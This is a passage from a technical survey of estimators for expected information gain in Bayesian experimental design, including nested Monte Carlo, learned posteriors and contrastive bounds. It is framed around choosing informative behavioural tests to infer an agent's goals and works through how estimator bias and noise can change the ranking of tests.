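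The exact sum makes this bound unnecessary when the list of goals is short. The bound is more useful when there are too many goals to sum over and the outcome is simple. Foster and colleagues suggest learning a distribution over whichever has fewer dimensions, the unknown or the outcome. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on coating car bodies, with three unknown parameters. With ten measurements per experiment, the upper bound was closer to a high-quality reference value. With 50, the lower bound was closer, helped by a network that compressed the measurements to ten numbers. A tester with a few goals and long trajectories is in a situation like the 50-measurement case.

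The lower bound is also easier to use when searching a continuous range of tests. Training and a better test both raise the bound, so one optimiser can train and search at the same time. With the upper bound, the optimiser must lower the bound by training q while raising it by changing the test, which Dong and colleagues describe as a harder problem.

### Removing the remaining bias

Both bounds keep a gap that more samples cannot close if the learned function cannot represent the true distribution. Foster and colleagues' variational nested Monte Carlo closes it by using the learned posterior as a source of inner samples. For each outcome, it draws M goals from q(goal | y) and estimates p(y) by importance sampling:

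p(y) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | θₘ) p(θₘ) / q(θₘ | y)

Plain nested Monte Carlo is the special case in which q is the prior. Unlike Beck and colleagues' Laplace method, the learned version does not need a separate search for the posterior's peak each time, and q does not have to be normal.

The estimate is biased upward for any finite M. Foster and colleagues prove that this bias never increases as M grows and disappears in the limit, even if q is wrong, provided that q covers every goal that could have produced the outcome.

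Even a mediocre q can help a lot. Consider the level with one junction, where all goals θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the agent turns towards the coin with probability θ. After such a turn, the posterior density is 2θ. If q is halfway between the prior and the posterior, with density 0.5 + θ, the relative variance of each inner draw falls from 0.33 to 0.10, and the bias falls by the same proportion.

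The tester first trains q with only a few inner draws per outcome, then fixes q and increases N and M. The error falls quickly at first and then at the slower rate of ordinary nested Monte Carlo. In Foster and colleagues' tests, the error kept falling after the errors of the two simpler bounds had levelled off.

### When the tester can only draw samples

The upper bound and the variational nested estimator both require p(y | goal). If the surrogates return only samples, the tester can learn that distribution too and use the average of log₂ [ q(y | goal) / q(y) ] as the estimate. Foster and colleagues fit both q(y | goal) and q(y) by maximizing the probability they assign to the simulated outcomes.

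The result is not a bound, because the two errors have opposite signs:

estimate − EIG = KL( p(y) ‖ q(y) ) − average over goals of KL( p(y | goal) ‖ q(y | goal) )

Suppose that in test A the learned probabilities of ending at the coin are 0.7 for the coin-seeker and 0.3 for the other surrogate, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. If the learned overall probability is 0.6, the errors nearly cancel and the estimate is 0.270 bits. If it is 0.7, the estimate is 0.367 bits. The absolute error is at most the sum of the two divergences, so training both parts well still makes the estimate accurate.

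A tester with a list of goals can restore the guarantee by calculating q(y) as the weighted average of the learned q(y | goal), instead of learning it separately. Foster and colleagues prove that the estimate is then a lower bound. This holds because wₖ q(y | goal k) / q(y) now sums to 1 over the goals, which makes it a classifier. In the example, q(y) becomes 0.5 and the bound is 0.241 bits.

| Estimator | Needs p(y \| goal)? | Direction of the bias | Reaches the EIG with unlimited computation? |
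|---|---|---|---|
| Learned posterior | No | Down, on held-out rollouts | Only if q can match the posterior |
| Learned outcome distribution | Yes | Up | Only if q can match p(y) |
| Variational nested | Yes | Up | Yes |
| Learned likelihood and outcome distribution | No | Either | Only if both can match |
| Plain nested Monte Carlo | Yes | Up | Yes |

### How the estimators compare in practice

Foster and colleagues tested the estimators on four problems:

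- In the A/B test, the experimenter decides how to split ten participants between two groups.
- In the preference task, the experimenter makes offers to an agent to find the point at which it is indifferent.
- The mixed-effects task is a questionnaire in which individual differences between participants are a nuisance.
- The extrapolation task uses observations in one region to predict an outcome where no experiment is possible, much as a tester might want to predict behaviour in a situation too dangerous to create.

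Each estimator had 10 seconds of computing time, or 60 in the mixed-effects task. The table gives the squared bias in squared nats, averaged over the candidate experiments.

| Estimator | A/B test | Preference | Mixed effects | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned posterior | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.0023 | 0.00012 |
| Learned outcome distribution | 0.075 | 0.0011 | – | – |
| Variational nested | 0.003 | 0.0042 | – | – |
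| Learned likelihood and outcome distribution | – | – | 0.0031 | 0.000007 |
| Plain nested Monte Carlo | 4.70 | 0.076 | – | – |
| Laplace approximation | 0.0002 | 0.084 | – | – |

In the A/B test, nested Monte Carlo was typically off by about 2.2 nats (a squared bias of 4.70), compared with 0.12 nats for the learned posterior and 0.06 for the variational nested estimator. Very informative experiments like these are the hardest case for nested Monte Carlo. An even split has an EIG of 4.5 nats, so the average chi-squared distance between posterior and prior is at least 90. Even at that minimum, reducing the bias to 0.1 nats would take more than 450 inner goals per outcome.

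The A/B test also suits the learned methods unusually well, because the researchers chose families of distributions that included the exact answer. The Laplace approximation, which is exact for this model, did best. The preference task is a fairer comparison for the learned posterior, because the normal distribution it used was the wrong shape. The learned posterior's squared bias on this task was a little over half that of nested Monte Carlo. The learned outcome distribution did much better, but its family again included the right answer. In the mixed-effects task, both learned methods used the wrong shapes and still had small errors.

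Foster and colleagues also checked whether better estimates led to better experiments. In one simulation, they tried to infer an agent's utility function, which determines how much it values different combinations of goods. At each step, the agent compared two baskets of three goods and marked on a slider how strongly it preferred one over the other. Good questions are hard to find because the agent is predictably indifferent if the baskets are too similar, and its answer is either obvious or very noisy if they are too different.

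The researchers compared random questions with questions selected using nested Monte Carlo and the learned outcome distribution, with equal computing time for the last two. Over ten runs of each, random questions revealed almost nothing about the utility function. The learned method produced informative questions throughout, and its estimates approached the true values faster than those from nested Monte Carlo. Nested Monte Carlo produced poor questions in the early rounds, when the range of plausible utility functions was still wide, because few functions drawn from a broad prior fit any particular answer. A tester who knows little about an agent's goals would face the same problem with nested Monte Carlo.

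The methods are also fast enough for experiments with people. In a study of how people respond to cartoon faces, Foster and colleagues used the learned likelihood and outcome distribution to choose among 36 possible questions, with 30 seconds to update the model and pick the next one. Across ten trials, each with eight participants answering ten questions, the chosen questions left less uncertainty than random ones. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses their learned outcome distribution in a general system for adaptive experiments. The lower bound is also still used, for example in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026), which applies it to policies that choose a series of experiments.

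### Giving the predictor the right shape

The 2019 study mostly used simple families such as normal distributions. Dong and colleagues replaced them with normalising flows, neural networks that reshape a normal distribution through a series of reversible steps and can represent skewed distributions or several separate peaks. In a small problem with three unknowns, the flow's estimates closely matched the reference values and led to the correct choice of best experiment, while the normal distribution's estimates led to the wrong one.

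In a larger problem with 21 unknowns and 400 adjustable settings, they compared flows with the simpler distributions after a million simulations each. They also ran a large nested Monte Carlo estimate for the experiment each method chose.

| Learned posterior | Lower bound | Nested Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and gamma distributions | 12.07 nats | 24.28 nats |
| Normalising flow | 20.94 nats | 24.91 nats |

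The simpler method's bound was half the nested estimate, but the experiment it chose was almost as good. A loose bound can still lead to a good choice if it is loose by similar amounts across experiments, which is not guaranteed.

More flexible predictors need more training data. In the small problem, adding steps to the flow did not help much with 5,000 training samples but did with 50,000. Dong and colleagues suspect overfitting on the smaller set. With a few hundred rollouts, a simple classifier on a well-chosen summary may give a tighter bound than a large network that takes the whole trajectory as input.

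The estimate also depends on how the tester trains the predictor. Many programs for approximate Bayesian inference minimise the KL divergence from the learned posterior to the true one, the reverse of the divergence in the lower bound. Foster and colleagues give an example in which the true posterior has two peaks and the learned one is a normal distribution. Lower-bound training spreads the normal distribution over both peaks. Training with the reverse divergence does so only while the peaks are close together. Once their separation passes about 3.2, the normal distribution abruptly shifts to cover just one peak, so two nearly identical tests could get very different scores.

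A different problem arises if the tester thinks many agents have exactly the same value of some quantity. For example, the tester might give a probability of 0.3 to agents that ignore the coin, so that their weight on it is exactly zero, and spread the other 0.7 over positive weights. A continuous distribution gives any exact value a probability of zero. Cheng, Huan and Pan (2026) show in *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest* that the lower bound is then minus infinity, however flexible the distribution.

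This failure may go unnoticed if a program treats the density at zero as a probability. A narrow enough peak can make the density arbitrarily high, so the resulting score can exceed the true EIG, and more samples do not correct this. Cheng and colleagues solve the problem by learning the probability of the exact value separately and using a flow for the rest.

Klein, Neiswanger and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Simulation-Based Inference for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, compared several learned estimators using modern flows. One combines a learned likelihood with a learned outcome distribution. They present it as new, but it has the same form as Foster and colleagues' estimator. Another uses a learned posterior, and a third learns the ratio p(y | θ)/p(y) with a contrastive bound. In tasks where two hidden sources had to be located with ten noisy measurements, the differences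 between the three were mostly small compared with the standard errors, which came from only ten runs per method.

The search for the best measurement mattered more. When the sources were in two dimensions, starting the search from 256 points instead of one raised the information gained with the learned ratio from 5.7 to 7.4 nats. A tester with a short list of tests can avoid this difficulty by scoring them all. The search method also requires a simulator that responds smoothly to small changes in the test, and simulators of agents with discrete actions rarely do.

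Klein and colleagues also returned to the utility-function problem, using a learned posterior to update beliefs after each answer and a contrastive bound to choose the next question. After ten questions, this method had gained 16.0 nats, compared with 14.0 for the best earlier method, a trained policy for choosing questions. But it did worse than the trained policies in the first few rounds. Klein and colleagues suggest that the learned posterior became more accurate as answers accumulated.

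## Contrastive bounds: comparing the true goal with sampled alternatives

Contrastive bounds can avoid the extra rollouts needed to train a learned predictor. They use the same inputs as nested Monte Carlo, but they include the goal that produced the outcome in the average over goals. This makes the estimate too low on average rather than too high.

### Prior contrastive estimation

Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, brought the idea to experimental design as prior contrastive estimation (PCE). As in nested Monte Carlo, the tester draws a goal θ₀ from the prior, runs its surrogate once to get an outcome y, and draws L other goals, θ₁ to θ_L. The average in the denominator now covers all L + 1 goals:

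PCE = average of log₂ [ p(y | θ₀) / ( (1/(L + 1)) Σₗ p(y | θₗ) ) ], with l running from 0 to L

In the earlier level with one junction, a surrogate with θ = 0.7 turned towards the coin, and four fresh goals had θ values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.55. Including 0.7 raises the average to 0.58, which reduces the outcome's contribution from 0.35 bits to 0.27.

The goal that produced an outcome usually gives it a higher probability than a random goal would, so including it tends to raise the denominator and lower the score. This effect always outweighs the upward bias from the logarithm, which can be shown by shuffling the L + 1 goals into a line-up and using the outcome to infer which position holds the producing goal. Every position is equally likely at first, so the uncertainty about the position is log₂(L + 1) bits. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each position after the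 outcome is p(y | θₗ) divided by the sum of these likelihoods over the line-up. The logarithm in the formula is log₂(L + 1) plus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct position. Its average is the information that the outcome provides about the position when the line-up is known.

The outcome depends on the line-up and the position only through the goal at that position, so its total information about the two together is the EIG. The chain rule splits this total:

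EIG = information about the line-up + PCE

Neither part can be negative, so PCE never exceeds the EIG. It also cannot exceed log₂(L + 1), the initial uncertainty about the position.

The gap is the information the outcome gives about which goals are in the line-up. For example, if the agent goes straight for the coin, the line-up probably contains a goal in which the coin has value. With L = 0, the line-up contains only the producing goal, so the gap is the whole EIG and the bound is 0. As L grows, the producing goal becomes one of many and the gap shrinks. Foster and colleagues prove that the bound never falls as L increases. Their analysis also implies that the gap, in nats, is at most the average chi-squared distance between posterior and prior, divided by L + 1.

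### The ceiling in an example with 64 goals

Suppose there are 64 equally likely goals. One test always reveals the goal, so its EIG is 6 bits. Another reveals only which of 16 groups of four the goal belongs to, for an EIG of 4 bits. With L = 7, the bound cannot exceed 3 bits for any test.

In both tests, an outcome has probability 1 under the goals that fit it and 0 under the rest. If B of the seven alternatives also fit, the outcome's average probability across all eight goals is (1 + B)/8, and it contributes 3 − log₂(1 + B) bits. Each alternative fits with probability 1/64 in the first test and 1/16 in the second. Averaging over B gives the first row of the table.

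| L | Ceiling | Test that reveals the goal | Test that reveals the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 bits | 2.89 bits | 2.59 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 63 | 6 bits | 5.18 bits | 3.82 bits | 1.36 bits |
| 1,023 | 10 bits | 5.96 bits | 3.99 bits | 1.97 bits |
| Exact EIG | – | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |

With seven alternatives, the estimates still rank the two tests correctly, but the difference between them shrinks from 2 bits to 0.30. Sampling the alternatives at random also adds noise. An exact sum over the 64 goals would give 6 bits for every outcome of one test and 4 bits for every outcome of the other. With L = 7, the contributions have standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.56 bits, respectively, so the tester would need about 20 outcomes per test before the difference was twice its standard error.

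The bound can still be too low when L is large enough for the ceiling to reach the EIG. With L = 63, the ceiling equals the first test's EIG, but the bound is 0.8 bits below it.

### Enclosing the EIG from both sides

Nested Monte Carlo leaves the goal that produced the outcome out of the average and gives an upper bound. The contrastive bound uses the same L + 1 probabilities, so a tester can calculate both with almost no extra computation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the contrastive bound that simulates a batch of goals and outcomes and uses the other goals in the batch as alternatives for each outcome. Dinkel and colleagues reused goals in the same way for nested Monte Carlo.

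*Deep Adaptive Design* proves that both bounds approach the EIG at a rate of 1/L. When L is large compared with the chi-squared distance, their errors are nearly equal and opposite, so their midpoint is much closer to the EIG than either bound. For the earlier level with ten junctions, which has an EIG of 1.232 bits, L = 100 gives bounds of about 1.218 and 1.246 bits.

In the 64-goal example, the upper bound is infinite for both tests because sometimes none of the alternatives fits the outcome. *Deep Adaptive Design*, which trains a network to choose each experiment in a series, uses the lower bound for training partly because the upper bound can grow without limit.

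Its results also show that the interval widens for more informative experiments. In one problem, the experimenter has 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources of a signal. Measuring at random places gave an EIG between 8.30 and 8.32 nats, while measuring where the trained network chose gave an EIG between 10.93 and 12.38 nats. These figures are averages over simulated runs, so the tester should add a margin for noise at each end.

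Researchers now use very large numbers of alternatives so that the ceiling does not limit their estimates. *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (2026) reports both bounds with 2,048 simulated outcomes and a million alternatives, or five million in some tasks. A million alternatives put the ceiling at 13.8 nats. *JADAI* (2025), which trains experiment selection and inference together, adjusts L to each problem because of the ceiling, and *MD-BED* (2026) uses the same two bounds together for experiments with several designers. Such large numbers are practical when a short formula gives the probability of an outcome, but much less so when each probability requires a planner to solve a new problem or a neural network to process a whole trajectory.

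### Drawing alternatives that fit the outcome

Importance sampling can improve the lower bound too. Adaptive contrastive estimation (ACE), also from Foster and colleagues, draws the L alternatives from a learned posterior q(θ | y) and weights each goal's probability by p(θ)/q(θ | y):

ACE = average of log₂ [ p(y | θ₀) / ( (1/(L + 1)) Σₗ p(y | θₗ) p(θₗ) / q(θₗ | y) ) ]

With L = 0, p(y | θ₀) cancels and ACE becomes the learned-posterior bound from the previous section. If q is the prior, the weights are all 1 and ACE becomes PCE. If q is the true posterior, every term in the sum equals p(y) and the bound is exact for any L. An imperfect q still gives a lower bound, and under mild conditions the gap shrinks to zero as L grows. Leaving θ₀ out of the sum gives the variational nested estimator, which is an upper bound, so the same q can be used for both bounds.

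In the 64-goal example, suppose a classifier has learned to recognise which group of four the goal belongs to but cannot distinguish the four goals in that group. For the test that reveals the goal, the learned-posterior bound is 4 bits. ACE draws seven alternatives from the correct group and gives 5.68 bits, almost twice the 2.89 bits that PCE gives with the same L.

This bound still has a ceiling, but a higher one. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023) show in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* that the alternatives can add at most log(L + 1) to the learned-posterior bound. The number of alternatives needed to close the gap left by the learned posterior therefore grows exponentially with the size of that gap.

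They measured this on neural networks that generate images from a hidden code, where the code corresponds to the goal and the image to the outcome. For one network, the true information was 34.21 nats. A thousand samples from the prior gave a lower bound of 6.91 nats and a million gave 13.82, each the highest value possible with that many samples. With a learned posterior, a thousand samples gave 31.69 nats and a million gave 34.10. But for another network, with about 26.5 nats of information, a million samples from a learned posterior gave only 16.98.

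Annealed importance sampling worked on both networks. It moves each sample from the starting distribution towards the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions. With 30,000 of these, the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.1 nats on each network. In theory, the gap is inversely proportional to the number of intermediate distributions if the samples settle fully at each one. However, the steps must run one after another, and each needs new probability calculations. This would take too much computation for most agents, but it could provide a reference value for checking a faster estimator on one test.

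### When the surrogates return only samples

PCE and ACE need p(y | θ). InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 for learning useful representations of data, replaces this probability with a learned score f(θ, y). The score can be any positive number, and training should make it high when the outcome fits the goal. Dividing each score by the sum over the line-up gives a guess at the probability of each position, so

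InfoNCE = log₂(L + 1) − log loss of the guesses

Guesses from Bayes' rule have the lowest possible average log loss, so InfoNCE never exceeds PCE, and therefore never exceeds the EIG. As with the classifier bound, this holds only if the tester evaluates the score on rollouts that were not used to train it.

Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that InfoNCE is a lower bound. They also point out that the best score is p(y | θ) multiplied by any function of the outcome y alone. This factor is the same for every goal being compared, so it cancels, and the network doesn't have to learn how common each outcome is.

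The contrastive bound needs only samples from the prior, while the learned-posterior bound also requires the prior's density. This could help a tester who asks a language model to describe possible goals but doesn't know how likely the model was to write each description. For a list of goals with known weights, a classifier is simpler, and its estimate is not capped below the entropy of the prior.

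In most training programs, the alternatives for each outcome are the other examples in the batch, so a batch of 256 caps the bound at 8 bits. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that raising this cap takes larger batches and much more computation. The best score is the same for every batch size, so the cap matters mainly when measuring the information, and a tester can train with small batches and evaluate with a large one. Poole and colleagues also construct a family of bounds that raise the cap by log(1/α), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0.01 raises the cap by 6.6 bits but makes the estimates noisier.

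### Searching for informative experiments

Foster and colleagues used the bounds to search for experiments, adjusting the experiment's settings by gradient ascent while training q. They compared ACE, PCE and the learned-posterior bound on five problems. In three of them, they reported the EIG of the chosen experiments:

- In an epidemic among ten individuals, the experimenter chooses two times at which to count the infected.
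- In a regression problem, the experimenter sets 20 inputs for each of 20 measurements, for 400 settings in all.
- In a drug-screening problem, the experimenter chooses 100 predicted binding strengths at which to test compounds, to learn how well the predictions identify compounds that really bind.

The table gives the EIG in nats, or lower and upper bounds where it could not be calculated accurately. For the first two problems, the baseline is Bayesian optimisation, which searches using noisy EIG estimates without gradients. For drug screening, the baseline is a selection by experts, scaled down to 100 compounds.

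| Method | Epidemic | Regression | Drug screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.983 | 16.1 to 20.7 | 1.0835 to 1.0852 |
| PCE | 0.982 | 16.6 to 21.5 | 1.0825 to 1.0839 |
| Learned posterior | 0.982 | 16.4 to 21.1 | 1.0780 to 1.0794 |
| Baseline | 0.973 | 7.3 to 9.6 | 1.0191 to 1.0227 |

The regression search used only ten alternatives per outcome, so PCE could not exceed 2.4 nats, yet the search found experiments with an EIG of at least 16.6 nats. A bound can be far too low and still rise and fall with the EIG closely enough to guide a search. The large advantage over the baseline may come more from using gradients than from contrastive bounds, because all three gradient methods did about equally well.

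PCE is weak in high dimensions. In a fourth problem, where the exact EIG is known, the experimenter divides an advertising budget among regions to learn about demand. PCE did well with few regions but got worse as their number grew, because draws from the prior rarely matched the outcome. ACE and the learned posterior kept working, helped by a family of distributions that included the true posterior.

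The fifth problem repeated the earlier task of inferring a utility function from comparisons between baskets of goods, this time with 20 questions in a row. ACE and PCE both reduced uncertainty faster and further than the learned outcome distribution from the 2019 study, while the learned posterior did less well. Foster and colleagues suggest that PCE kept up with ACE because later answers change the posterior only a little, so goals drawn from the current weights already fit the next answer. A tester who has already run several tests on an agent may likewise gain little by using ACE instead of PCE. Across the five problems, ACE generally matched the better of the other two, and Foster and colleagues recommend it as the default.

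The epidemic problem also has only 66 possible outcomes, so the researchers could sum over them instead of sampling. Without the sum, the EIG of the experiments found with PCE fell from 0.982 to 0.971, and the EIG of those found with the learned posterior fell to 0.932.

For a series of tests, the probability of the whole history replaces p(y | θ). *Deep Adaptive Design* used this version to train a network that asks people 20 questions about whether they prefer money now or more money later. With 5,000 alternatives, the lower and upper bounds on its EIG were 5.02 and 5.12 nats, compared with 4.45 and 4.54 for the best existing method. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) extends the bound to nuisance parameters, so it rewards only information about the quantities of interest. A tester could use such a bound to learn an agent's goal without rewarding information about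 its skill.

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) applies the sequential bound to a discrete set of hypotheses about which of many factors, and which pairs of factors, affect a result. With 15 factors there are about 2¹⁰⁵ possible answers, far too many to sum over. The number of possible descriptions of an agent that may or may not want each of many things would grow in the same way. The researchers sample alternatives from the possible answers and integrate out the size of each effect exactly, so the bound measures only information about which factors matter. Maximising the bound did not stop the network from repeatedly choosing nearly the same experiment, so they added a penalty to prevent this.

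### A limit on all lower bounds from samples

A ceiling that grows with the logarithm of the number of samples also applies beyond contrastive methods. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit for any method that uses N samples of two variables to compute a lower bound on their mutual information, provided the bound holds with 99% probability for every distribution. When N is at least 50, such a method will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability, even if the true information is far greater. In a related setting, where one distribution is known exactly and the other only through samples, the limit is about ln N.

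The proof uses the fact that N samples of a variable with an enormous number of rare values will usually contain no repeats. A variable with only a few times N² values can also produce N samples without repeats, and its entropy is at most the logarithm of its number of values. A method that must be right for both variables therefore cannot report an entropy above that logarithm. McAllester and Stratos also identify an error in a published proof that MINE, a popular neural estimator, avoids this exponential need for samples.

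The limit hardly matters for a short list of goals, since with 1,000 samples it is 18.8 nats (27 bits) and ten goals have an entropy of at most 3.3 bits. It matters for very large goal spaces, but there the tester can avoid it. The tester chose the prior and can calculate its entropy, so only the classifier's log loss has to be estimated from samples. The log loss is an upper bound on the remaining entropy, and McAllester and Stratos note that upper bounds of this kind are not subject to the same limit. Suppose there are a million equally likely goals and a classifier has learned to recognise them all. A thousand held-out rollouts can then support a bound close to 20 bits, as long as the classifier never gives any goal a probability so small that one mistake could greatly raise the average loss. InfoNCE comparing 1,000 goals, by contrast, could not exceed 10 bits.

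Annealing is possible if p(y | θ) is also known. McAllester and Stratos instead propose giving up the guarantee, learning two distributions and subtracting their estimated entropies. Their estimator has the same form as the one in the previous section that uses a learned likelihood and outcome distribution. In their experiments with artificial data, it did better than existing lower bounds.

### When to sum over the whole list

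If the tester has a short list of goals and can read the surrogates' action probabilities, there is no reason to sample alternatives. With five goals, the exact sum takes five probability calculations per outcome, while PCE with L = 7 takes eight and is still biased. With 64 goals, PCE with L = 7 takes an eighth as many calculations as the exact sum, but PCE needed 1,023 alternatives to bring both scores in the example within 0.05 bits of their true values. That is 16 times as many calculations per outcome as the exact sum takes.

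## How estimation error changes the order of tests

The tester uses the scores to decide which test to run, so an error does harm only if it changes the order. For any two tests,

estimated gap = true gap + difference in bias + noise

where the gap is the first test's score minus the second's. If both scores are 0.1 bits too high, the gap is still right. If only the worse test's score is too high, the order can reverse, and repeating the estimate will not correct it.

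### When tests share a bias

*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) gives an example of a large but harmless bias. The paper uses the neural estimator MINE to choose when to take blood samples in a drug study. The estimates settled well below the true values, but the same experiment still ranked best.

A decision tree sorts examples into classes by asking a series of questions, and the program that builds it often picks each question by its plug-in information gain. The candidate questions correspond to tests and the classes to goals. This method relies on the estimates sharing a bias, which leaves their order unchanged. *Improved Information Gain Estimates for Decision Tree Induction* (Nowozin, 2012) shows that if every question splits the examples in two, the Miller–Madow correction shifts all the scores by the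 same amount, so it makes the estimates more accurate but never changes the choice. Grassberger's correction depends on the individual counts, so it can change the choice. Over 30 data sets, it gave more accurate trees on 18, less accurate ones on eight, and ties on four. The largest improvement, from 49.1% to 54.9% accuracy, came on the data set with the most classes, 105.

Two tests have nearly the same plug-in bias if they have the same possible outcomes, the same number of rollouts and similarly random surrogates. For example, the surrogates in test A end at the coin with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and in a variant the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. With 20 rollouts per goal, the biases are 0.025 bits for test A and 0.021 bits for the variant. They differ by only 0.004 bits, while the true expected information gains differ by 0.16 bits.

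The bias differs much more between tests with different numbers of outcomes. *Decision Tree Induction Systems* (2013) cites a 1984 report that information gain favours attributes with many values. *Information gain ratio correction* (2018) describes the extreme case, in which an attribute with a different value for every example gets the highest possible gain. The usual remedy, due to Quinlan, is to divide the gain by the entropy of the split. With 20 rollouts per goal, this ratio is about 0.31 for test A and 0.15 for test B, the worthless open arena with 50 cells, so it correctly ranks A higher.

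But the ratio also penalises good tests that have many outcomes. Suppose a maze has 50 alcoves, and each surrogate always finishes in one of 25 that the other never enters. This test always reveals the goal, so its EIG is 1 bit. Its outcome entropy is 5.64 bits, so its ratio is only 0.18, compared with 0.28 for test A, even when every probability is exact.

Huan and colleagues note that the bias of nested Monte Carlo also depends on the experiment. In *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems*, Huan and Marzouk (2011) measured a bias of only about 0.5% with 1,000 inner samples and expected it to have little effect on the choice of experiment. But they measured it at a single experiment, and the order of experiments depends on how the bias varies between them.

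### Tests A and B at different budgets

According to the first-order formulas, test B's plug-in score, which is entirely bias, drops below test A's at about 62 rollouts per goal. The formulas understate test B's bias at that number of rollouts, so the exact average scores cross later, at about 77.

The table adds the noise, which I treat as roughly normal at the larger budgets.

| Rollouts per goal | Average score, test A | Average score, test B | Chance that B ranks first |
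|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 bits | 0.68 bits | 98% |
| 50 | 0.29 bits | 0.41 bits | 89% |
| 100 | 0.28 bits | 0.22 bits | 16% |
| 200 | 0.28 bits | 0.10 bits | under 0.1% |

At 100 rollouts, the estimates rank the tests correctly on average, but the gap of 0.067 bits is about as large as its standard deviation of 0.069 bits, so the tester still picks the worthless test about one time in six.

Bias causes most of the ordering errors. Subtracting an estimate of this bias from each score reduces the chance of a wrong order at 50 rollouts from 89% to about 2%. The estimate comes from the first-order bias formula for unrelated goals and outcomes, with all possible outcomes counted.

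The tester can also reduce the noise in the gap between two scores without reducing the noise in each score. Dinkel and colleagues use the same sampled parameters for every experiment, a technique called common random numbers. If a sample contains parameters that are easy to identify, all the scores rise together and much of the error cancels in the gap. Sharing samples clearly improved nested Monte Carlo in all three problems where they tested it both ways.

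The bootstrap can help judge whether a gap between two experiments is real. It takes the difference between their scores for each sampled parameter, resamples these differences with replacement many times, and counts how often their average is positive. This measures noise but not bias. With 20 rollouts per goal, a bootstrap of the plug-in scores would favour test B over test A nearly every time.

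### What each estimator does to the ranking

| Estimator | Usual error | Typical effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over goals | None, apart from noise | Close tests may swap places |
| Plug-in counts | Too high | Favours tests with many possible outcomes |
| Nested Monte Carlo | Too high | Inflates the most informative tests |
| Contrastive bound | Too low | Compresses the top of the ranking |
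| Classifier on held-out rollouts | Too low | Penalises tests whose outcomes are hard to learn |

Nested Monte Carlo usually only widens the gap between good and bad tests, but it can rank an occasionally very informative test above a steadily informative one. For example, suppose there are 128 equally likely goals. In a fork test, half of the goals send the agent left with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01. In a door test, a door opens in 15% of runs, and the other runs reveal nothing about the goal. Behind the door are 128 rooms, one for each goal. The agent picks a room at random 10% of the time and otherwise enters the room for its own goal.

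| Inner goals per outcome | Fork test | Door test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 bits | 1.05 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.92 bits | 0.89 bits |
| Exact EIG | 0.92 bits | 0.88 bits |

With 100 inner goals, the sample often misses the one goal that best fits the room, which inflates the door test's score.

Contrastive bounds rarely reverse the average order to this extent, but they shrink the gap between good tests, as in the earlier example with 64 goals, so noise can more easily change the ranking.

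A classifier with too little training data can rank a perfect test below a mediocre one. In the maze with 50 alcoves, a classifier might keep a table of counts that includes one imaginary run per goal in each alcove. It would then have to learn separately which surrogate uses each alcove.

| Training rollouts per goal | Alcove test (EIG 1 bit) | Test A (EIG 0.278 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.24 bits |
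| 20 | 0.27 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 50 | 0.50 bits | 0.27 bits |

These are average scores on fresh rollouts. Plug-in counting would score the alcove test correctly but overrate the open arena. Running both methods is useful because if a test scores high by counting and low by classification, either the counting score is spurious or the classifier needs more training data.

### The highest score is usually too high

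Choosing the highest of many scores creates another error, even if the estimator is unbiased, because it favors tests whose scores were raised by noise. The table shows how much the highest score exceeds the true EIG on average when T tests have the same true EIG and independent, normal noise. The last column is for copies of test A, each scored from exact log ratios with 100 rollouts per goal, which gives each score a standard deviation of 0.057 bits.

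| Number of equal tests | Average excess, in standard deviations | Average excess for copies of test A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.03 bits |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.09 bits |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.11 bits |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.14 bits |

With 20 copies, the highest-scoring one gets about 0.38 bits instead of 0.28. Choosing it does no harm because the tests are equally good. But if the tester has decided to stop when no remaining test is worth at least 0.3 bits, the inflated score would make them continue.

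A test with a noisy score is more likely to rank first than an equally good test with a steady score. Using four times as many rollouts halves the noise and therefore the overestimate in the top score.

### Checking an order before acting on it

The simplest check is to rank the tests on one set of rollouts and score the winner again on another. If the estimator is unbiased, the second score is unbiased too, because the chance errors that favored the winner in the first set do not carry over. Rescoring does not correct a wrong choice of test, however. It also does not remove the estimator's own bias, so test B would average 0.68 bits in both sets if each had 20 rollouts per goal.

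Repeating the estimate with twice as many rollouts can reveal that bias. Going from 20 to 40 rollouts lowers test B's average estimate from 0.68 to 0.48 bits but barely changes test A's. When the bias is roughly proportional to 1/R, the tester can remove most of it by doubling the estimate from the larger set of rollouts and subtracting the estimate from the smaller set. This gives test B about 0.06 bits with 40 and 80 rollouts. It gives 0.28 bits with 20 and 40, the same as test A, because the bias is not yet roughly proportional to 1/R with so few rollouts.

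A stricter rule accepts an order only if the better test's lower bound exceeds the other test's upper bound. A difference in bias then cannot cause a wrong decision, but noise still can, so the tester should leave a margin between the two bounds. If the bounds are too loose, the order stays undecided.

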